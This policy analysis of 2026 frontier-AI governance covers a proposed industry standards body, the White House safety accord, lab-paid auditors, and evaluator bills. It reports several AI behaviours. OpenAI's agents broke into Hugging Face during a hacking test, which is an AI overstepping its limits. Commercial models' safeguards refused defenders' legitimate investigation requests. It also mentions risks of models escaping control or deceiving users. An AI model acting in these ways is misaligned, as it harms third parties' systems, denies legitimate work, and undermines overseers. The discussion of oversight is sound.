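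The government will probably have to keep running some tests itself. The NSA's test of hacking abilities is classified, and engineers need security clearances for the most sensitive work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hassabis wanted his standards body to do this work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Without a formal link to the government, the Authority might not see the results of these tests, so it could approve a model that the NSA already considered dangerous.

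Testers also have to keep their questions out of the lab's training data. If they send held-out questions to a model running on the lab's computers, the lab can record them and train on them. The Authority would need either a copy of the model on machines that the lab cannot monitor, or a way to check that the lab is not keeping the questions. Labs would be reluctant to hand over a copy because someone might steal it. The White House framework deals with that risk through its high-security environments and access logs. A private body would have to build something similar or use the government's.

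### What independent testing would cost

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, about three times FINRA's total spending per employee. This estimate is the best available guide to staff costs.

Suppose five labs each release six frontier models a year, and each review takes ten engineers one month. The 30 reviews would take 300 engineer-months, or 25 engineers working all year. If another 25 engineers wrote new tests, paying all 50 would cost about $50 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum's entire revenue would pay for three of them.

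Neither Hassabis nor Thomas estimates the cost of computing. A test with thousands of short questions is cheap to run, but some of the most important tests have a model work for hours as an agent, and testers must repeat them because results vary. If each model needed 1,000 such runs at $100 each, a review would cost $100,000 and the year's 30 reviews would cost $3 million. At $1,000 per run, computing would cost $30 million, still less than the engineers. Across those two prices, the total would be $53 million to $80 million, or about $18 million to $27 million for each of three founders. These are rough assumptions, and tests that retrain a model to see whether that removes its safeguards could cost much more.

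The founders could afford this, but they would have more trouble finding 50 people who can do the work and do not already depend on a lab. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that expertise has increasingly moved to private companies and that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. They also point out that the science is immature. Models soon reach top scores on a benchmark, results come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the system. Even a well-funded, independent tester could therefore offer only provisional assurance for some years.

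### How the plan compares with FINRA

The Authority takes FINRA as its model, but the plan so far lacks most of the features that give FINRA its power:

| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must belong? | Every firm that deals with the public | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody; membership terms undecided |
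| Who pays? | About 3,200 firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly industry | Not reported; presumably the founders |
| Who appoints? | Firms elect seven industry governors; the board appoints the other governors | Not specified | The founders' working group is discussing the first leaders |
| Who can overrule? | The SEC, then the federal courts | Federal overseer, powers not specified | No government supervisor |
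| Who tests? | FINRA's own examiners, who can demand records | The body itself, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided |
| What happens to a member that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Eventually, no US release | Not set out |

Unlike a broker that leaves FINRA, a lab that left the Authority could keep selling its models. If the three founders shared the budget equally, a founder that left would also take away a third of the Authority's funding. The Authority's strongest penalty may therefore be publication, as it is for MLCommons. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the founders have not set out any enforcement powers.

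The Authority would avoid FINRA's constitutional problems because it would have no power delegated by Congress. Its founders would still have to worry about antitrust law.

Thomas has published the most detailed design for a stronger body. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to belong, and a federal supervisor would update this threshold, because existing members would want to set it to their own advantage. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and each new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group. A charge on companies that sell computing power would pay for the body, which would make it less dependent on any one lab. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write it instead.

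Thomas argues that such a body could be more independent of the president than a federal agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss a private board. This advantage is limited because, in Thomas's design, the supervisor approves the rules and the budget, can veto new governors and hears appeals. A president who controlled the supervisor could therefore still put great pressure on the board. Weakening the supervisor would reduce that pressure but expose the body to the constitutional challenges that FINRA faces.

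Making membership compulsory would take an act of Congress. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that meet standards CAISI has approved. That would give the Authority a meaningful penalty without a new law, but it would also bring back the government involvement that the founders have decided to do without for now.

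### The critics and the labs' reply

Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis, which damaged public trust in the ratings. Under their proposal, labs could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but no money from an AI company would go to the people who define what "safe" means. Public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. The labs would also commit funding and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

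Other critics want the government to write the rules. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator that sets minimum standards, never lowers them and can intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt review by a judge. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question. Supporters of self-regulation reply that government is too slow or too political. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops faster than federal rulemaking, although the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

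Smaller competitors object to who is in charge. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis's text partly addresses this objection, because it exempts less capable models and would treat any organisation whose model meets the benchmarks as a frontier lab. How well this answers the objection depends on the benchmarks, which the founders' own body would set under the current plan.

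The labs have a stronger case on funding. Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million a year, so a government tester would struggle to hire the people it needs, and few organizations other than the labs could pay them. But this is an argument for industry funding, which can be combined with compulsory fees and a board that the industry does not control, as it is at FINRA.

The labs can also fairly say that they asked for federal oversight before Washington declined to provide it. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a proposal for federal regulation. In September, a day before the report on the Authority appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called at the UN Security Council for national and international standards. A voluntary body could be a reasonable stopgap if its founders keep pressing for a law.

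The labs' history gives some reason for doubt. 李 reports that, according to a person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation. All three of the Authority's founders also founded the Forum, which abandoned its promise of an outside advisory board. The Authority may also launch too late for some of its work. Companies that signed a separate accord with the White House have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the Authority does not launch until 2027, the labs will have chosen those auditors before it can certify any.

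## The White House accord of September 2026 and auditors paid by the labs

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement on the safety of frontier models. Its full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). Each company promised to control the risks of its own models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results.

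Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The signatories also agreed that it might make sense to turn the promises into law "over time".

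### The four layers

The Indian news agency ANI published long extracts from the text. The first layer is a set of controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as people intend, in training and after release. These must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must stop models from breaking into computer systems on their own. The last requirement followed a series of incidents that summer. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

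Including training matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it uses the model.

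In the second layer, an internal team makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. In the third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. If a company intends its controls to be weak, an auditor can truthfully report that they work as intended. The outside auditors of Responsible Care had a similarly narrow task, and their certificates had no detectable effect on emissions.

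The fourth layer is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditors and must make sure managers act on them. The committee could have real power over a chief executive, depending on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 had no system for checking compliance, so even a narrow audit improves on them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

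### The dates agreed in December

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has undertaken to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
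| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract with one. The standards the auditor will apply are not due until a month later, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so six auditors could approve quite different levels of safety.

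Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is also the director of national intelligence and oversees America's spy agencies. Nguyen and colleagues had warned that the testing of frontier models could end up under the intelligence services. The accord does not do this, because auditors report to each company's board, not to Clayton.

### What the signatories left open

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. In practice, each company chooses its own auditors. The published text sets no qualifications for auditors, gives them no right to see particular information and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might certify auditors later.

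Because of these gaps, a company could satisfy the accord with an audit at either end of the four levels of assurance proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest level is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have named outside evaluators. Anthropic is working with three:

- METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities of AI agents and the risks they pose
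- SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that built the Virology Capabilities Test
- Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture

In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four research organisations that examine AI models for safety risks. The auditors under the accord may differ from those on either company's list, because a lab could also hire a conventional audit firm.

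### Evaluators inside the labs

On September 12, before the accord, Amodei promised to bring "embedded evaluators" into Anthropic. These are outside experts who work inside a lab for months with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. Altman endorsed the idea for OpenAI within days.

As late as October 5, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and forbidding anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information from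 reports, not to approve their full text.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

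This is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and, unlike METR, need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of a company risk report.

METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic publicly, which is better evidence of independence than a contract. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of AI that does AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. But public criticism does not oblige Anthropic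 to delay a model, and METR's agreement gives METR no power to delay one.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot ask for different examiners. Anthropic chose METR, wrote the tiers and decides who moves up a tier.

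In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), the law professor Evelyn Aswad, who has served on Meta's Oversight Board, raises what she calls "inconvenient" questions about whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. One reason to share her doubt is that even an evaluator with a right to publish has to consider whether the lab will give it access again. Anthropic's own conditions for a good evaluator include owning no shares in the lab and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR has relied mainly on donations, so it comes close to meeting the financial condition. Operational independence is harder for any evaluator when the lab provides its office, computers and data.

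Faculty's owner, Accenture, helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models, so a damaging report by Faculty could hurt Accenture's business.

OpenAI's terms are weaker. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessment team. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property and will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these details largely from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors.

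Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will use its own software to monitor training, fix unwanted behaviour and improve OpenAI's models. If it later had to judge whether the models were safe, it would be judging its own work.

Employees are often the best source on what a company is doing wrong, and METR had proposed that evaluators be able to interview them in private. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be less willing to talk to evaluators.

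Auditors are also short of time and staff. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days investigating OpenAI on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Whether the FTC could enforce the promises

The accord has no legal force, but a company that breaks a public promise may still be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and has often done so against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. The agency must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions.

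Some of the promises would suit such a case. If a lab told customers that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC could check the claim against the facts. The signatories have made it harder to argue that customers don't care about the promises by declaring that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". Lawyers may therefore advise the labs to keep their promises vague, which would also make the audits less useful.

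The penalties are also limited. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order and seeks fines if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order on user privacy. A company could also leave the accord openly. Its customers would then not be misled, so the FTC could not use deception law to make it have an audit.

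The FTC is unlikely to bring such a case against the president's wishes. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not work for the president, so the labs have more reason to worry about them.

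### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Gujarat already required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside audit every year. The auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and wrote a report for the regulator. But the factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

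The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and her co-authors randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four features:

- **Assignment:** each factory got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
- **Payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory.
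- **Re-checks:** independent engineers visited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- **Bonuses for accuracy:** in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system and found that 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The ordinary auditors had reported that 7% did. A suspiciously large number of their readings were just below the limit.

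Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules but continued to report falsely under the old ones. The difference therefore came mainly from the terms of the job, not from the honesty of the firms.

Factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its audits.

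The auditors got all the changes at once, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, because an auditor who didn't fear losing customers could still have invented readings to save effort.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when AI labs choose their auditors. A lab can avoid auditors with a reputation for harsh reports, and auditors know this, so the lab can influence them without offering a bribe or even complaining. The experience of firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat also suggests that hiring people of good character is not enough, and so a lab cannot adequately defend its choice of evaluator by pointing to the evaluator's reputation.

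Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of AI, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and they design their tests in different ways. If evaluators could work at only one lab at a time, the six signatories would need six qualified organisations. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen METR.

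The engineers in Gujarat could also compare a factory's emissions with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed limit for most risks, and their results may not hold outside the settings they tested. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to groups of agents. Two teams could disagree about whether a model would deceive its users without either making a mistake or lying. A bonus for matching the second team's results could lead evaluators to copy one another.

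Random assignment also conflicts with embedding evaluators in labs. An auditor can learn to measure a new factory's smoke fairly quickly, but an evaluator may need months to understand a lab's internal systems. Rotating evaluators between labs would waste some of that knowledge and carry it to competitors, which the labs fear. Longer appointments would reduce both problems but give the evaluator and the lab more time to become too close, the danger Ayres and Braithwaite described.

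The largest difference is that Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator with power over the factories, while under the accord an auditor's report goes to the company's own directors. In Gujarat, truthful reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator could act on the findings.

Parts of the Gujarat system could still work with only a few evaluators. The labs could pay into a common fund, and someone they do not control could assign the evaluators, even if not by lottery. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests with the same model and settings. This would catch results that an evaluator had invented, left out or described too favourably, even if the teams disagreed about what the results meant. CAISI could do this work if it had enough staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a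 separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could manage such a pool.

### Two bills that would put evaluators into law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with other sponsors on July 23, 2026. The bill developed from their June draft on licensing independent verification organisations. That draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

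Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation would have to find that a company's safeguards are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is much harder to judge than whether the company's controls work as intended. OpenAI supports the requirement for audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

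The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea and campaigns for it, argues that competition would improve testing methods faster than fixed rules would. But if developers choose among the licensed verifiers, competition could reward the most lenient. The threat of losing a licence would discourage leniency only if the government found the bad audits. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before an accident exposed it. Regular re-checks of its audits would reveal the problem much sooner.

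Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Commerce Department would keep a register of evaluators, who would periodically assess frontier labs and their models. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no other agency or official could halt it.

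The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An evaluator that discovered a serious weakness would not have to report it under the 72-hour rule if the danger was not yet imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

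| Question | The accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may verify? | No stated qualifications | Organisations with a government licence | Evaluators on a Commerce Department register |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company, in practice | Probably the company | Probably the company |
| Who pays? | Not specified; presumably the company | Probably the company | The company may pay, whatever the result |
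| What does the verifier judge? | Whether controls work as intended | Whether safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | The lab and its models, including any imminent risk of the listed kinds |
| What can follow a bad finding? | Action by the company's board | The government could halt a dangerous deployment | A judge could suspend the model |

Either bill would let a government act on what evaluators find, which the accord does not. But both appear to leave the choice of evaluator to the lab. Anthropic's ban on payment by results would prevent the crudest form of corruption, but an evaluator on a flat fee still has a reason to please the lab if it wants to be hired again.

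Congress had passed neither bill by mid-October, but California had already started to act. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both, acknowledges that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced labs and whether to define an adequate audit. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would override state rules on third-party audits. If Congress passed it, California might lose the power to impose stricter terms on the labs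 and their auditors.

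## The 2026 dispute among AI companies over shared standards

In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies argued in public about whether to share safety standards and whether a law should back them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted shared standards and a law to back them. Meta and Nvidia said that each company should take care of its own products. Microsoft and xAI praised some of the proposals but did not help found the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Critics of each camp accused it of protecting its sales.

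### How well business explains the positions

The clearest commercial difference between the companies concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that people run, whoever made it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argued in July that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open-weight models.

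That month, dozens of companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. The table compares what each company sells with its response to the letter and its other public positions. The responses and positions come from company announcements and leaders' statements. Many of the statements are quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), TechCentral and Social Media Today.

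| Company | What it mainly sells | Open-weight models | Joint standards body | Binding federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing, mostly closed models | Signed the letter | Founder of the Authority | For, once voluntary tests have proved reliable |
| OpenAI | Access to mostly closed models | Signed the letter | Founder of the Authority | For national standards and a regulator |
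| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Did not sign; wants rules for their particular risks | Founder of the Authority | For, including power to block a release |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Signed the letter | Praised Hassabis's proposal | No clear position |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed the letter | Against | Against anything that delays releases |
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed the letter | Companies should solve safety themselves | Against rules that slow innovation |
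| xAI | Access to its Grok models | Plans to publish Grok's weights | Called Hassabis's proposal a good starting point | No clear position |

Some of these positions suit the companies' interests. Nvidia wants more models, and Anthropic is wary of free ones. The three companies that would write the Authority's standards support it, while Meta, which the standards might cover later, does not.

Commercial interest does not explain other companies' positions well. Google and OpenAI sell closed models but signed the letter, so selling closed models does not necessarily make a company hostile to open ones. Elon Musk's xAI competes with both companies and plans to give away its model weights. Musk also wrote "Dario is right" about Amodei's call for a slowdown, which would restrict xAI too.

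Commercial interest can explain almost any position after a company has taken it, so it is a poor way to predict positions. For example, Google rents out computing power, so it may profit from open models, and OpenAI gave up very little by signing a letter.

### Meta's and Nvidia's case against new oversight

Mark Zuckerberg thinks the biggest danger is that one government or company will gain too much power over AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He wants to prevent this by giving everyone access to the technology. In an August essay, he warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. The reviews that Hassabis proposed, lasting up to 30 days, could cause a delay of that length.

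Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for slower AI development, especially of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. Zuckerberg replied three days later that labs already have good reasons to be careful, because customers don't want agents that ignore instructions and companies face "significant liability" for harm. He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

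The Muse delay shows that a company can act alone when it expects customers to reward it. This is less likely when the harm would fall on people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Liability is supposed to give companies a reason to prevent such harm, but it works slowly, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The sum is large enough to influence a company's decisions, but the settlement came more than a decade after both products launched.

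Zuckerberg called outside evaluators industry best practice and wanted a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Under his approach, however, Meta would continue to choose its own evaluators. In Gujarat, letting companies choose their own auditors produced false pollution reports.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has similarly argued that AI safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve. Both men nonetheless signed the White House accord, which creates no joint body or regulator.

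### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists 37 founding members. The alliance has since grown to more than 100 members, including Amazon but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

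Members contribute software, such as Microsoft's system for coordinating several AI agents to find security flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is working on a way to verify an agent's identity before it can use a company's systems. The alliance therefore resembles a standards consortium, but it also lobbies. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes blanket restrictions on them. The Trump administration was then considering a broad ban on Chinese open models, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. NVIDIA's announcement sets no safety test for members' models and no penalty for an unsafe one.

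Nvidia's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using commercial closed models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the agents.

This is good evidence that defenders need capable models that will not refuse their requests. It is weaker evidence against restricting open models, because labs could give vetted defenders a version of a closed model with fewer safeguards. But defenders who relied on that version would need the lab's approval before an attack began.

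Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Anthropic and OpenAI. They can belong to both because the groups do different work and neither requires its members to oppose the other. Microsoft can warn OpenAI about a jailbreak through the Forum and publish a security tool through the alliance. It also sells computing power to customers who run open and closed models, so it has reason to join discussions of rules for either. Nvidia itself says the world needs both open and closed models.

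Such memberships are weak evidence of a company's convictions because they require so little of it. A company's decision whether to join a body that could delay its products would be stronger evidence.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to hurt its competitors. In October 2025 he called its approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

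Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that supports Sacks, makes the economic part of the charge, arguing that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb but a start-up cannot. A $2 million audit would take about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August. The same audit would take a fifth of the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million. The column argues that liability is fairer to small firms because it grows with what a product does.

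Anthropic replies that small firms would not have to pay. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most capable models.

These exemptions answer much of the objection, but they don't help a company that is about to reach the frontier. It would pay little until it had a model good enough to compete with Anthropic's, and then it would face the full cost, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If lawmakers use a fixed amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations, they will catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. They could instead cover only models that advance the state of the art, which would raise the threshold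 automatically. But the rules could then miss a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because a rival had already released a better one.

Sacks himself favoured a threshold that rises with the state of the art when he was more open to a self-regulator. In All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026), a podcast from July, he said he could potentially support Hassabis's proposal on five conditions:

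- The body must represent the whole industry, including start-ups and open-source developers.
- It must review only models that advance the state of the art.
- It must deal only with catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- It must be voluntary until it has proved that it works.
- It must replace a new government regulator, not add to one.

According to Sacks, Hassabis thought these were good ideas. But Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that by late August Sacks was calling the plan a "Trojan horse". He said the "self-regulatory" label disguised a new regulator that would answer to the government and test models before release. Hassabis's text had included federal oversight and eventual compulsory testing from the start, so these features alone do not explain the change. In the meantime, officials had worked on a plan for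 a regulator under the SEC, which may have made the prospect more real to Sacks.

The planned Authority would have no government supervisor, which removes one of Sacks's objections. But it fails his first condition as long as only the three founders control it.

Sacks also predicts long queues. He said on the podcast that the Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, takes five to nine years to certify a new aircraft design. AI companies release new models every few months, so even a small fraction of that delay would be serious. But Amodei's proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also let the government authorise competing private testers, which could shorten the queue.

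In 2024, before this dispute, Wei, Ezell and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies shaping the agenda, meaning the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen described direct advocacy, and ten described influence over academic research. These counts reflect the experts' opinions and do not measure how often companies succeeded.

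The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Sacks, by contrast, fears rules that are too strict for small firms. If the experts are right, companies can also capture policy by persuading a government to do nothing, so Meta's and Nvidia's efforts deserve as much suspicion as Anthropic's.

### Competition from cheaper Chinese models

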